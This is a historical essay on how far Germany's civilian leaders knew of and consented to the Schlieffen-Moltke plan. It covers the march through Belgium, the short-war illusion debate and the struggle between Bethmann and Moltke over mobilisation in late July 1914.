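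Görlitz calls Schlieffen's relations with Hohenlohe and his successor, Bülow, quite superficial. Bülow nevertheless knew about Belgium. In his memoirs he says that in 1904 or 1905 he told Schlieffen that Bismarck had thought it foolish to add Belgium to Germany's enemies, and that Schlieffen agreed. Bülow wrote the memoirs after Germany had lost the war and used them to make himself look wiser than his successors, so his objection may have been milder than he remembered, or he may never have made it. Snyder thinks Bülow simply gave way. Either way, he took the matter no further, although he remained chancellor until 1909 and the army renewed the plan every year.

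When King Leopold II of Belgium visited Berlin in January 1904, Wilhelm II greatly alarmed him by pressing him to side with Germany in a future war. Wilhelm himself told Chancellor Bülow about it. From then on, at the latest, a German chancellor had reason to treat Belgium as a political problem that needed a decision.

### Moltke's memorandum to Bethmann

In a memorandum of December 1912, Moltke argued for attacking France first and told Bethmann that the offensive would require violating Belgian neutrality. He wrote that the German army would meet the British expeditionary force in Belgium and would also have to fight the Belgians unless Germany could reach an agreement with them. He still considered an advance through Belgium more promising than a frontal attack on the French fortresses.

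A chancellor who had read this could not later claim to be unaware of the plan to march through Belgium or the risk of war with Britain. Bethmann may have given the passage little thought, because Moltke was mainly arguing for a larger army and used the plan to justify it. But Bethmann had real power when the argument reached him, since Moltke needed his support to get a new army bill through the Reichstag. Earlier that month he had rebuffed the first proposals of both the army and the navy. He is not known to have objected in a comparable way to the march through Belgium, and in 1913 he backed a bill that enlarged the army for a war it intended to begin there.

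### Jagow's objection

The only serious challenge came from the Foreign Office. Jagow became state secretary in January 1913, learned of the plan soon afterwards and told Moltke that an invasion of Belgium would bring Britain into the war. He asked whether the General Staff could do without the invasion, and Moltke replied that it could not.

Moltke was less sure of himself than this reply suggests. Snyder discusses a 1913 memorandum, probably Moltke's response to Jagow, in which Moltke expressed serious doubts about whether the plan was politically wise and whether it would work. He kept the plan because every alternative seemed worse to him. Snyder believes that the General Staff ruled out sounder alternatives because they did not promise a rapid and decisive victory. If so, Jagow had found a weak point. Moltke had admitted doubts about the plan's political wisdom, which was the Foreign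 Office's concern, and a more persistent minister could have taken those doubts to the chancellor or the emperor, but Jagow is not known to have done so.

Jagow's character may be part of the reason. Zilch (2023), in *Gottlieb von Jagow und die Kriegsschuldfrage 1918 bis 1935*, an edition of Jagow's post-war papers, endorses a description of him as clever and capable but timid, cautious and averse to conflict. He had at first turned the post down, fearing intrigues in Berlin. The edition also shows that after the war he worked, mostly out of sight, with the section of the Foreign Office that fought the charge of German war guilt. This gave him a strong motive to remember that he had warned the generals, so his own account calls for caution. Moltke's memorandum supports him here, though, if Snyder has identified its purpose correctly.

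### What the civilians told the public

Whatever his private doubts, Jagow soon gave assurances in public. On 29 April 1913, during the Reichstag budget committee's discussion of the new army bill, a Social Democrat said that people in Belgium feared a German invasion. Jagow replied that international agreements provided for Belgium's neutrality and that Germany was determined to respect them. When another Social Democrat pressed him, he said that he had nothing to add. Josias von Heeringen, then minister of war, who had also received Moltke's memorandum, told the committee that Belgium played no part in the reasons for the bill, which rested on the situation in the east. A semi-official newspaper printed the exchange the next day.

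Jagow could hardly have explained the war plan to a parliamentary committee, but he could have declined to answer. Bethmann had come closer to declining in 1911, when the Belgian government asked him for a public declaration to calm opinion. He assured the Belgians privately that Germany had no intention of violating their neutrality, but refused to say so in the Reichstag because France would then feel safe in the north and concentrate its troops in the east. It is not certain how much of the plan he knew then, but his reason for refusing shows that he already thought of Belgium as part of Germany's military position towards France.

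The Belgian king received a franker account than the Reichstag did. When Albert I, Leopold's successor, visited Potsdam in November 1913, Moltke talked to him openly about letting German troops through and tried to intimidate both him and his military attaché. Albert became more determined to defend his country's neutrality against any invader. Until shortly before the invasion, his government did not know for certain who its enemy would be. The Belgian General Staff correctly foresaw the direction of the German advance, but concern for neutrality kept the army from deploying in time.

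### What the General Staff kept from them

None of these disclosures is known to have covered the plan for a surprise attack on Liège, which Moltke needed because he had decided not to invade the Netherlands. According to Ritter, Bethmann learned of the plan only on 31 July 1914.

Later work, including Van Evera's, has mostly supported Ritter on this point. Stein, who puts much more weight on the civilians' consent, writes that the planned coup further reduced the opportunities for diplomacy, but does not say that anyone had told Bethmann about it. Bethmann's ignorance is difficult to prove, and he had good reason after the war to minimise what he had known, but the General Staff's habits make it believable. *The General Staff at war* (2016), a chapter of Mombauer's book on Moltke, quotes a Major von Nida, who left for Liège with the first troops. He remembered going to the General Staff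 on the evening of 1 August to fetch "the familiar secret maps for the attack". If Ritter is right, Bethmann had heard of the operation only the day before, although officers of von Nida's rank already knew those maps well.

Because Bethmann did not know of the planned attack on Liège, he could misjudge what he did know. Moltke had written in 1912 of a possible agreement with Belgium, and a reader who knew nothing of Liège could imagine diplomats negotiating one while the armies assembled, but the attack left them only hours. Bethmann could also suppose that Dutch neutrality was safe, since Moltke's plan went round the Netherlands, but the plan could do so only if Liège fell quickly. On 29 July he was prepared to give Britain a promise about the Netherlands that the German army might have broken within two weeks if Liège had held out.

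### The neutrality offer of 29 July

That promise was part of Bethmann's bid for British neutrality, which the ambassador, Goschen, telegraphed to London the same night. The terms show a good deal about what the chancellor knew, because he offered to respect Dutch neutrality as long as Germany's enemies did the same, but promised only that Belgium would keep its territory after the war.

The difference between the two promises matches the war plan exactly. A minister who did not know which neutral country the army intended to cross would have had no reason to make different promises. Bethmann also told Goschen that any operations in Belgium would depend on France, although Moltke had told Bethmann eighteen months earlier that any offensive against the French required invading Belgium. On the same day, Jagow sent the German minister in Brussels a sealed envelope containing the demand for passage.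 When Goschen asked about the French colonies, Bethmann said he could not extend the offer's assurance to them.

Grey refused on 30 July, saying that the chancellor was in effect asking Britain to bargain away its obligation or interest in Belgian neutrality, and that Britain could not entertain such a bargain. The next day he asked France and Germany whether each would respect that neutrality if the other did. France said yes. Jagow told Goschen that he would have to consult the emperor and the chancellor first, and that he doubted they would reply at all, because any answer would disclose part of Germany's campaign plan. This strongly suggested to the British that the plan involved violating Belgian neutrality.

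In a telegram of 1 August, printed in *A Popular History of The Great War*, Grey reported telling the German ambassador that the German government's reply on Belgian neutrality was "a matter of very great regret". He had also said that if one side violated that neutrality while the other respected it, it would be extremely difficult to restrain public feeling in Britain. Berlin therefore had a plain warning from the British foreign secretary before any German soldier entered Belgium. The General Staff had already decided to disregard such a warning. The Bavarian envoy reported on 4 August that the General Staff did not consider even British neutrality a sufficient reason to respect Belgium's.

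### The admission of 4 August

Belgium refused the German demand on 3 August. In its reply, reproduced in *Germany's Passage through Belgium*, it cited the treaties of 1839 and the guarantee of the King of Prussia, and argued that "no strategic interest" could justify such a breach of law. Bethmann conceded the legal point in the Reichstag on the afternoon of 4 August. He said that German troops had occupied Luxembourg and had perhaps already entered Belgium, in breach of international law. He admitted that the protests of both governments were justified, spoke openly of "the wrong" that Germany was committing, and promised to make it good once the army had reached its military goal. He argued that Germany was acting in self-defence and that necessity knows no law.

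He also gave the deputies a reason he should have known was misleading. He said that France stood ready to invade Belgium, and that France could wait but Germany could not. He was right that Germany could not wait, but Moltke's memorandum had not cited a French threat to Belgium as a reason for the march.

Bethmann's admission of wrong is among the better evidence of what he thought, since it hurt his own side and he made it on the day of the invasion. German nationalists held it against him. In December 1914, after the army had found Belgian papers in Brussels about pre-war talks with British officers, he retreated from it and claimed that Belgium had already compromised its neutrality. He did not have these papers when he accepted the invasion, so they cannot have been his reason.

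### The "scrap of paper"

That evening Goschen called on Jagow to demand that Germany withdraw from Belgium, and Jagow refused. He defended the march with Moltke's arguments, citing the French fortresses and the need for speed against Russia, although he had disputed the plan with Moltke eighteen months earlier.

Goschen then went to see Bethmann and found him very agitated. By the ambassador's account, the chancellor spoke for about twenty minutes and complained that Britain was going to war just for a word, "neutrality", and just for a scrap of paper. The scrap of paper was the treaty of 1839, and the phrase became one of the most damaging remarks of the war. The journalist Dillon (1914) predicted in *A Scrap of Paper* that it would stick to the chancellor's memory like the shirt of Nessus, the poisoned garment that killed Hercules. The book was in its third edition by the end of the year.

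The exact wording of the famous remark is uncertain. Goschen wrote a telegram about the conversation that night, which the Berlin telegraph office accepted but apparently never sent. The British government published a dispatch that he dated 8 August, after his return to London, and he may have sharpened the chancellor's longer and more confused complaint. Nobody else was in the room to confirm his account.

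Bethmann, however, did not deny using the phrase. In an interview with an American news agency in January 1915, he disputed only its meaning. He said he had meant that Britain was fighting for its own interests and that the treaty was worth no more than a scrap of paper to the British. This is a strained reading of the words Goschen reported. His exact words matter little to the question of whether he consented to the invasion. A few hours before he spoke to Goschen, he had publicly admitted that Germany was breaking the law, and on 29 July he had already tried to secure British neutrality without promising to respect Belgium's.

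### Approval or submission

Ritter and Stein use largely the same record. Ritter was appalled by Holstein's reply. He thought it showed that the political leadership had abdicated before even asking whether the march was necessary, and he saw the later chancellors as bound by that surrender. Stein rejects this contrast and argues that the political leaders "explicitly gave" their approval and submitted voluntarily.

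Saying that the civilians "explicitly" accepted the plan to march through Belgium slightly overstates the evidence. Holstein gave the clearest approval, but he ranked below the chancellor and spoke before the plan had reached its final form. Bülow acquiesced, Bethmann raised no known objection when Moltke wrote to him, and Jagow objected before giving in. A chancellor's silence after reading the memorandum is a form of consent, but it is not the same as a considered decision. The claim that the civilians accepted the plan "voluntarily" is easier to defend. Schlieffen would have had no reason to sound out the Foreign Office in 1900 if he had thought its opinion irrelevant, and the civilians refused other military requests, including Moltke's hints at a preventive war in the spring of 1914, without losing their posts.

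Ritter's strongest reply is that the chancellors and foreign ministers who consented were poorly placed to object. The law gave a chancellor no right to alter a war plan. Mombauer writes that the emperor had nothing but contempt for civilians and that the officer corps largely shared his attitude. She quotes Wilhelm Groener, a General Staff officer, who regretted after the war that the army had let its hostility to diplomacy become so pronounced. Bethmann wrote in his memoirs that a layman could not presume to judge military possibilities, still less military necessities. This deference predated Schlieffen. Leo von Caprivi, a general who served as chancellor from 1890 to 1894, believed that every political question ultimately came down to a military one.

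These conditions explain why the civilians gave way, but they do not show that anyone forced them to. Ritter's definition of militarism does not require force either. A government that willingly lets its generals decide whether to invade a neutral country fits the definition at least as well as one whose generals have overruled it. Stein's correction therefore weakens Ritter's claim that the statesmen were helpless more than his claim that the state they served was militarist.

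Liège is the exception, because the civilian leaders could not approve an operation they had not heard of. It took away time that Bethmann may have been counting on in the last days of July, when he was still trying to separate Britain from its partners. But he had known since December 1912, when Moltke told him, that the army would march through Belgium and expected to find British troops there.

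## Whether the generals expected a short war

Bethmann accepted the march through Belgium although he thought it would bring Britain into the war. This risk would have mattered less if the war ended before Britain could raise a large army, and Bethmann expected a "brief storm". Historians long assumed that his generals did too. Either the generals made this mistake and passed it on to him, or they recommended a war that they privately thought would exhaust Germany, in which case it matters what they told him.

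The short-war illusion thesis holds that leaders went to war in 1914 because they expected it to be brief. As early as 1958, the historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote that most people in 1914 had expected a brief struggle and had not taken Lord Kitchener, the British field marshal, very seriously when he predicted at least three years (cited in David Morgan-Owen, *Imagined War*, 2025). The thesis bears the name of L. L. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973), a study of German policy from August to December 1914. Farrar's evidence was German, but Morgan-Owen credits him with popularising the idea of a general illusion, which became the consensus in the 1970s and 1980s alongside the cult of the offensive. The thesis makes the decisions of 1914 look rational, since people who expected another short war like that of 1870 could accept a risk that would have been mad if they had foreseen four years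 of war.

Stig Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, rejected the view that the German General Staff expected a short war. He argued that Moltke, the head of the General Staff, and his colleagues knew the war would be long and that Germany would therefore very probably not win it. Holger Herwig (2002), in *Germany and the short-war illusion*, reached similar conclusions and saw in them "a much darker side to Berlin's decision for war". In her 2001 study of Moltke, Mombauer argues that his calls for war were too frequent and, as the years went by, too confident to dismiss as a weak man's bluster. If all three are right, Moltke feared a long war but kept calling for war anyway.

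### What the generals said about a long war

Germany's most famous soldier, Field Marshal Moltke the Elder, had warned publicly that the next war could be long. In May 1890, as a deputy, he told the Reichstag that the age of cabinet wars, which governments fought for limited ends, was over. Only people's wars remained, he said, and one between the great powers might last seven years or thirty. He cursed whoever started such a war. He had seen the French fight on for months in 1870–71 after he captured their emperor and destroyed most of their regular army.

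According to Stein, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, two leading German military theorists, also expected a long war. Goltz had argued in *Das Volk in Waffen* ("the nation in arms", 1883) that a future war would demand the mobilisation of the whole people. *The Ambivalence of Learning*, an essay on the German military, traces all the General Staff's planning debates up to 1914 to the single problem of how to win quickly in the age of the people's war.

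In a 1909 essay, three years after he retired, Schlieffen argued that long wars had become impossible because nations now depended on uninterrupted trade and industry and could not afford to keep millions of men in the field. Stein finds similar reasoning in the War Ministry, where officials assumed that the side that lost the opening battles would give up rather than ruin its economy. But even if a long war would be ruinous, governments might still fight on rather than surrender, as they did after 1914.

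The younger Moltke disagreed with Schlieffen before succeeding him. During a staff ride in Lorraine in June 1904, he wrote home that their opinions could hardly be further apart. In January 1905 Wilhelm summoned him to the palace because Bülow had reported that Moltke did not want to become chief of the General Staff. According to Moltke's letter of 29 January, he told the emperor that the army's annual war games were useless, since Wilhelm's side always won and regularly captured five or six hundred thousand men within a few days. Schlieffen had explained to him that an emperor could not lose to one of his own generals.

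Moltke said that real war would be different from the games, and he doubted whether anyone could direct such enormous armies as a single force. He said Germany would face a nation in arms, and no decisive battle would settle the war. It would be a long struggle with a country that would not admit defeat until its whole strength was broken, and it would leave the German people utterly exhausted even if they won. Wilhelm replied that he had not known anyone was rigging the games in his favour, and he thanked Moltke for his frankness. He had already rejected a suggestion to make Goltz chief of the General Staff, and a year later he appointed Moltke.

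The letter comes from the edition of Moltke's papers that his widow, Eliza, published in 1922. Mombauer calls the edition "thoroughly unreliable" because Eliza selected and edited the material when the question of war guilt dominated German politics. Moltke's eldest son burned most of the remaining papers in 1945. The letter portrays Moltke as far-sighted and reluctant, which suited Eliza's purpose. Moltke also had reason to stress the difficulties of a job that he feared and was trying to avoid. But the prediction of exhaustion is unflattering to him because he later pressed for war. Several things he did in office also fit the prediction.

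### Stocks, soldiers and the Dutch "windpipe"

An army that expects to fight for years needs far more food and ammunition, and the factories to replace them. Schlieffen had not asked for such supplies. According to Stein, Moltke did, but the War Ministry, which was responsible for providing them, frustrated his plans because it believed the opening battles would decide the war. Moltke had no authority to order stocks himself.

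Moltke had more success in asking for men. From the end of 1912, influenced by his staff officer Erich Ludendorff, he demanded a massive expansion of the army. Russian rearmament was the main reason, but Stein thinks Moltke's expectation of a long war also contributed, because the side that could mobilise all its resources would eventually win a war of attrition. The War Ministry had long preferred a smaller army of well-trained troops, and two of Falkenhayn's predecessors as minister worried that too many reservists would dilute it. Moltke got only part of what he wanted, according to Christian Stachelbeck's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016) in 1914-1918-Online.

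Moltke could decide not to invade the Netherlands without anyone's consent, because the deployment plan was his own. He called the country a "windpipe" through which Germany could still import goods if the British navy closed German ports. 1914-1918-Online attributes the decision partly to his growing fear of a blockade. Stein takes it as clear evidence that he did not expect a short war, since a blockade would have had little time to hurt Germany if it won quickly.

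Moltke's decision to spare the Netherlands made the whole campaign depend on taking Liège by surprise. His willingness to take that risk suggests that he considered a long war quite likely, although a cautious planner might have done the same without expecting one, and sparing the Dutch also meant one army fewer to fight. The need for surprise also left diplomats less time to prevent a long war.

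### Why Moltke kept a plan he doubted

Moltke's plan could succeed only if the army defeated France within about forty days, yet he had told the emperor that no modern nation would collapse after one decisive battle. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because after a victory in France, Germany would still have had to defeat Russia and possibly Britain. Stein points out that the General Staff never worked out the eastern half of the Schlieffen Plan. Moltke could consistently have hoped to beat France in six weeks and expected to fight the others for years, with Germany importing goods through the neutral Netherlands.

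This does not fully remove the contradiction. In 1905 Moltke was evidently thinking of France when he spoke of a country that would fight until its whole strength was gone, but in his memorandum of December 1911 he relied on a quick French collapse. He may have changed his mind, or he may have used whichever argument suited the occasion, since the memorandum had to justify attacking France first.

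Allan Mitchell (1998) reviewed *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg*, a collection that includes an essay by Förster on the same subject. He thought Förster had failed to explain why Moltke, if he was so pessimistic, modified the plan instead of scrapping it and urged an early attack whenever the political circumstances looked favourable. Mitchell also said that Förster weakened his own case by repeatedly saying that a firm judgement would have to wait for further research.

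Most specialists say that German officers attacked because they feared a long war. Morgan-Owen writes that the General Staff wanted to win before the Entente's larger populations and economies could produce superior armies. On this reasoning, Moltke did not have to think the attack in the west would probably succeed, only that it offered a better chance than standing on the defensive, which would lead to the long war he dreaded. Whether this was sound depends on how bad the defensive alternative was, because a failed attack would leave Germany in the same long war with Britain as an additional enemy and many of its best troops dead. Attacking made sense only if Moltke thought a defensive war nearly hopeless. If Snyder is right that the eastern war game of 1912 was rigged, Moltke had not tested that belief fairly.

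Moltke's fear of a long war also explains only how he wanted to fight, not why he recommended war when he could have advised against it. Stein describes a growing fatalism in the General Staff, whose officers came to regard an imminent war as inevitable. If war was certain and Russia would be too strong to defeat by 1917, it was better to fight early with a poor chance of winning than to wait until there was none. This is what Moltke meant by "the sooner, the better" in December 1912. This reasoning answers Mitchell's second question better than any other explanation.

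Fatalism is still a poor justification. Whether war was inevitable was a political question on which a chief of staff had no special knowledge, and the great powers had settled one crisis after another without fighting, which was evidence against him. Morgan-Owen cites the historian Holger Afflerbach, who finds as much evidence that these crises taught Europeans to expect a negotiated solution as that they made war seem unavoidable. Mombauer stresses that Moltke also used his friendship with the emperor to press for war. In doing so, he helped to bring about the war he had forecast.

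Förster gave a less charitable explanation in a later essay, which Morgan-Owen quotes, arguing that the generals were prepared to risk war partly to keep "their elevated position in German society". This position rested on their claim that they could deliver victories. If the General Staff had admitted that it could no longer promise one, politicians might well have asked why officers deserved such privileges and so much money. The argument is plausible, but officers rarely put such motives on paper. Stein is sceptical of a broader claim by the historian Eckart Kehr, who wrote in the late 1920s that the army leadership cared mainly about protecting the political system from the Social Democrats. Stein thinks that historians have often greatly exaggerated such domestic motives, and that a comparative study by Dieter Storz has shown how much the German army cared about military efficiency.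 This criticism does not refute Förster's claim about professional standing, but that claim explains why the generals kept quiet about their doubts better than why they wanted to fight.

### Was there a shared belief in a short war?

Morgan-Owen extends the argument to the other powers, finding it "hard to sustain" the idea that soldiers or politicians on any side agreed in expecting a short war. Even advocates of the offensive did not always promise quick results. Ferdinand Foch, whose calculations about rifle fire had favoured the attack, also wrote that national wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. On one reading, Joffre meant his attacks of August 1914 to help persuade Germany to negotiate, rather than to decide the war in a single battle. Memories of a universal short-war mood are also unreliable. The British phrase "over by Christmas" became popular in the recruiting campaign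 after the war had begun, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

The British government acted as if the war would last. It insured merchant ships against war risks, bought up sugar, requisitioned millions of tons of shipping and began to raise armies that could not be ready until well into 1915. In mid-August Winston Churchill, head of the Admiralty, proposed building new destroyers and submarines and reviewing the position after the first six months of war. The comparison with Germany is awkward for Morgan-Owen's argument. German officers had known for years that they might face a blockade by the world's strongest navy, yet Stein finds "glaring flaws" in their economic planning and no thought about how the army and navy would work together.

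Thin preparation might mean that German officials expected a short war, or that preparing for a long one was nobody's job. Stein leans towards the second explanation, since only the emperor stood above the military, political and economic authorities, and he was overwhelmed by the task. But War Ministry officials refused Moltke's request, staking the army's supplies on a short war. Their refusal is better evidence of what they believed than a private letter is of what Moltke believed. Stein adds that Schlieffen's pupils in the General Staff also widely expected a short war. Some people in France and Russia did too, thinking that British entry would end the war within four months by cutting off German trade.

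Morgan-Owen is therefore right that no consensus existed, at least in Berlin, where the ministry and the chief of staff disagreed. His inference that leaders in general knew what they were risking is less well supported. His best German evidence concerns senior officers, above all Moltke, and the chancellor did not automatically learn what the General Staff knew.

### What the civilians heard

Wilhelm had heard Moltke's forecast in 1905, if the letter is accurate. Even without it, he, Bethmann and Jagow could have known that a war might be long, since Moltke the Elder had said so in open parliament and Goltz had argued it in a published book. But there is little sign that the younger Moltke plainly told them he shared these fears once he was responsible for the war plan. In the spring of 1914 he assured Jagow that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. Mombauer writes that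 he tried to convince the civilian leaders that strong force could back up their foreign policy and that Germany should fight soon.

Moltke came closest to a warning in a memorandum that Bethmann received on 29 July. In it he predicted that a general war would destroy the civilisation of almost all of Europe for decades to come, and Bethmann could hardly have taken this to mean a short war. But Moltke did not estimate how long the war would last or admit that his plan might fail to shorten it. He went on to argue that Germany must not fall behind while its neighbours prepared, which made the warning a reason for haste.

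Bethmann could have learned more from Moltke's requests for stocks, because the War Ministry, which followed Bethmann's policy on armaments, was turning down these precautions for a long war. It is uncertain whether anyone explained to him why Moltke wanted them, but he had the authority to ask.

Morgan-Owen thinks that any illusions the General Staffs had did not decide anything, because civilians took the decisions for war in Germany, Britain and France, and their despair suggests that few of them expected a swift victory. Bethmann's talk of a leap in the dark fits this view better than his remark about a brief storm. Yet he gambled partly on the General Staff's opinion that Germany had a good chance of beating France and Russia if it fought soon, and he had no other military advice to check it against. Mombauer finds that German civilians often accepted military thinking uncritically,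 and here Bethmann accepted the part that Moltke chose to tell him.

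## Whether generals or civilians set the pace in the last days of July

Bethmann had no military advice except Moltke's, but he did not simply follow it in the last days of July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Wilhelm signed the German mobilisation order on the afternoon of 1 August. For about two days in between, the chancellor and the chief of the General Staff pushed for different policies. If Moltke's demands then decided the timing, Ritter is partly right about the end of the crisis, even if he is wrong about the beginning.

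### The halt in Belgrade

Wilhelm had come home early from a northern cruise, against Bethmann's urgent advice. On 28 July he read Serbia's reply to the Austrian ultimatum, found it conciliatory and decided that Vienna should settle for a diplomatic triumph. Under his "halt in Belgrade" proposal, the Austrians would occupy the Serbian capital, which lay just across their border, and then negotiate.

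Bethmann passed the emperor's proposal to Heinrich von Tschirschky, the ambassador in Vienna, that night. He added that the responsibility for any wider war must in all circumstances fall on Russia. Jarausch thinks he meant the proposal as a way to peace or, if it failed, as an alibi. Bethmann had also forwarded a British offer of mediation without endorsing it, because he did not want to embarrass Berchtold. By then Austria-Hungary was at war, and on 29 July its guns shelled Belgrade. The generals had not yet forced Bethmann to act when he weakened the emperor's proposal out of concern for his ally and for who would take the blame.

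### Moltke's memorandum of 29 July

The next day Moltke (1914) sent the chancellor the memorandum now available in English as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. Trachtenberg dates it a day earlier. Most of it is a political argument, and Moltke titled it an appraisal of the political situation, though historians usually quote its forecast of a ruined European civilisation and its warning against delay.

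He expected one mobilisation to lead to another. Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing to mobilise twelve in the districts of Kiev, Odessa and Moscow if Austrian troops entered Serbia. Austria-Hungary would then have to mobilise the other half of its army, which would make a clash with Russia inevitable. Germany could not let Russia crush its ally, so it would mobilise too. Russia would call up its remaining districts, claim that Germany was attacking it and obtain the support of France.

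Two of these steps are weak. Moltke gave no reason why a full Austrian mobilisation had to end in fighting, although armies could mobilise and wait. He also wrote that the clash would be the *casus foederis*, the event that obliges an ally to fight. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, points out that the treaty bound Germany to help only against unprovoked aggression by an Entente power, so Austria-Hungary's move against Serbia created no obligation. Moltke avoided this difficulty by calling the Serbian war a purely private conflict, which let him blame Russia for starting the trouble. He did not mention the halt in Belgrade, which might have stopped the sequence at its first step.

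He also left out the war plan. He told Bethmann that Germany would have to be ready to fight on two fronts, but not that it would attack France first, and he wrote nothing about Belgium or Liège. Bethmann already knew about Belgium, but he could not have learned from this paper how quickly mobilisation would turn into an invasion.

The English edition describes Moltke's memorandum as a push for pre-emptive mobilisation. Moltke certainly wanted to move the government in that direction, but he asked it only to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk a war with Germany. Two days later the government put that question to both countries, with time limits.

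Moltke also worried about appearances. He predicted that Russia would put off its formal mobilisation, force Germany to move first and then publicly blame Germany. Bethmann had the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion, that Germany should wait until Russia had mobilised.

### What German intelligence reported

Moltke's picture of Russian preparations came partly from the army's secret service, a section of the General Staff under Major Walter Nicolai. Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976) reconstructs its work in July 1914 from an unpublished history by one of its officers and from daily summaries that survived in the Württemberg archives. The service sent "tension travellers" into Russia, agents used in diplomatic crises to look for military preparations. On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess the reports, and from 27 to 30 July it issued a summary at about 4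 p.m. each day.

The first summary contained a serious mistake, the assumption that Russia had already ordered mobilisation in Kiev and Odessa. This was mainly because the German military attaché in St Petersburg believed so. His French colleague, whose country was Russia's ally, made the same mistake. By 29 July Moltke had corrected it, writing in his memorandum only of preparations to mobilise. On the night of 29–30 July and the following morning the service received better evidence. A traveller named Henoumont, back from his second trip to Warsaw, had seen many troop trains moving from Kiev towards the Austrian border, and an agent in Ukraine reported that a division had left Poltava for Kiev. The summary of 30 July listed places where the Russians had reportedly imposed martial law, among them Kovno, Grodno, Riga and Vilna.

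Troops at Kiev threatened Austria-Hungary, but Kovno, Grodno and Vilna lay on the side of Russia that faced Germany. The reports therefore gave the General Staff grounds for thinking that Russia was preparing for war with Germany as well. On 29 July the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, solemnly assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, calls this "certainly untrue".

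Straight after the war, the German government published only one of the four summaries, that of 29 July, so for decades historians saw little of what the officers had been reading. Trumpener concludes that the officers had more and better information about Russia than the published diplomatic documents show. He adds that this makes the generals' clamour for countermeasures "perhaps a bit more understandable". It does, but it leaves open whether countermeasures were the right response. Fischer had written that the generals were thinking only of their own timetable, while Trachtenberg uses Trumpener's findings to argue that they were reacting to Russia. Both can be true, because the timetable was why Russian preparations alarmed them so much.

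### How the western plan created a deadline

The Schlieffen–Moltke plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France before Russia was ready. Trachtenberg explains that any mobilisation Russia completed before Germany began its own shortened that time. If the Russians got far enough ahead, Germany would have to divide its army between the two frontiers and give up hope of a decisive victory in the west. Russian mobilisation therefore limited how long Germany could wait to attack France, even if the Russian army stayed behind its own border.

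On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on far-reaching preparations short of mobilisation and tried to keep them secret. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended using clever negotiations to "lull to sleep" the enemy's fears while the army got ready. On 30 July the French urged the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them. Trachtenberg infers that both governments knew the measures were risky, since Russia could have taken harmless ones openly. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section, wrote after the war that the matter was settled on 24 July and that the later telegrams between the two governments were only staging for a drama. Trachtenberg thinks this is perhaps too extreme, and Dobrorolsky may have confused his own section's view with the tsar's.

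Less time was at stake than the generals' language suggests. Van Evera thinks a secret start could gain two to four days, which is between a twentieth and a tenth of the time the plan allowed for the campaign against France. Moltke wrote that Russia could advance within a few days of announcing its mobilisation. This may have been true of the troops near the frontier, but hardly of the army as a whole. Losing a few days would have made a difficult plan somewhat worse, but Moltke treated it as a possible disaster.

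### The night of 29–30 July

On 29 July Moltke and Falkenhayn pressed for immediate mobilisation, and Bethmann refused. According to Jarausch, he argued that Britain would let Germany mobilise without intervening only if Russia had mobilised first. The generals gave way for the moment, but late that night they got Bethmann to warn St Petersburg and Paris to stop their preparations.

Bethmann also had domestic reasons for wanting Russia to move first. He had stopped the army from arresting Social Democratic leaders and was negotiating secretly with Albert Südekum, one of the party's deputies, who assured him that the party planned no strikes or sabotage. Bethmann then told the emperor that Russia must "ruthlessly be put into the wrong". Such remarks fit Fischer's view, but they also fit a chancellor who hoped to avoid war and wanted the country behind him if he failed.

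On 29 July Berlin learned of Russia's partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary and received Grey's warning that Britain would probably not stay out of a continental war. The warning came too late to stop Bethmann's bid for British neutrality. Jagow told Goschen the next morning that the chancellor would not have made the bid if he had heard from London a few hours earlier. At three in the morning of 30 July Bethmann telegraphed Vienna that he refused to let Germany be dragged into a world war. For the next day the chancellor set German policy, against the advice of the chief of the General Staff.

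### Two voices in Vienna

Bethmann kept up the pressure on 30 July with more telegrams and urgent long-distance telephone calls, but Berchtold would not compromise. In the speech to the Prussian ministers that Fischer misread, the chancellor also said that he would keep trying to preserve the peace as long as Vienna had not rejected his request. The Saxon envoy reported that the chief of the General Staff favoured war while the chancellor held back. His colleague from Württemberg wrote that control was slipping from the diplomats to the "warriors".

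That evening the generals demanded that the government set a deadline for deciding on mobilisation. Bethmann chose noon on 31 July and, until then, would allow only what he called purely defensive measures. He had kept the army from mobilising, but Moltke and Falkenhayn had set the pace on this point by getting him to accept a deadline before he knew that the tsar had authorised a general mobilisation.

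Moltke also went behind the chancellor's back and telegraphed Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, without authority from the government. In the message, which Conrad later printed in his memoirs, Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia at once and promised that Germany would mobilise as well. When Conrad showed it to Berchtold, the foreign minister, on the morning of 31 July, Berchtold asked who ruled in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann. Berchtold also had a message from Bethmann telling him to negotiate.

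Jarausch's account of 30 July suggests that there was little hope of moderation left before Moltke's telegram, because Berchtold had refused Bethmann's request all day without any encouragement from Moltke. Jarausch nonetheless writes that the telegram "snuffed out the last hope for moderation". The telegram let Berchtold go on refusing without fear that Germany would desert him, and it cancelled the only threat Bethmann had made to Austria-Hungary. Moltke and Conrad had corresponded for years as fellow chiefs of staff, but telling an ally to mobilise during negotiations was a political act, and nobody in Vienna could know whether the German emperor had approved it.

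### 31 July

The German corps commanders on the eastern frontier expected the next step. One of them, Hermann von François, rode along the border and telegraphed his wife on the morning of 30 July that the "music" was about to start. Officers in Berlin at first doubted the reports that Russia had moved from partial to general mobilisation. Jarausch puts the confirmation at nine o'clock on the morning of 31 July, but in other accounts the ambassador's telegram from St Petersburg came shortly before noon.

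On either timing, the news of Russia's mobilisation reached Bethmann before the noon deadline he had agreed with the generals. Nobody can say what he would have decided without it. When it came he gave way quickly, partly because he had told Moltke and Falkenhayn on 29 July that Germany must wait until Russia mobilised, and he had no other argument ready once Russia had done so.

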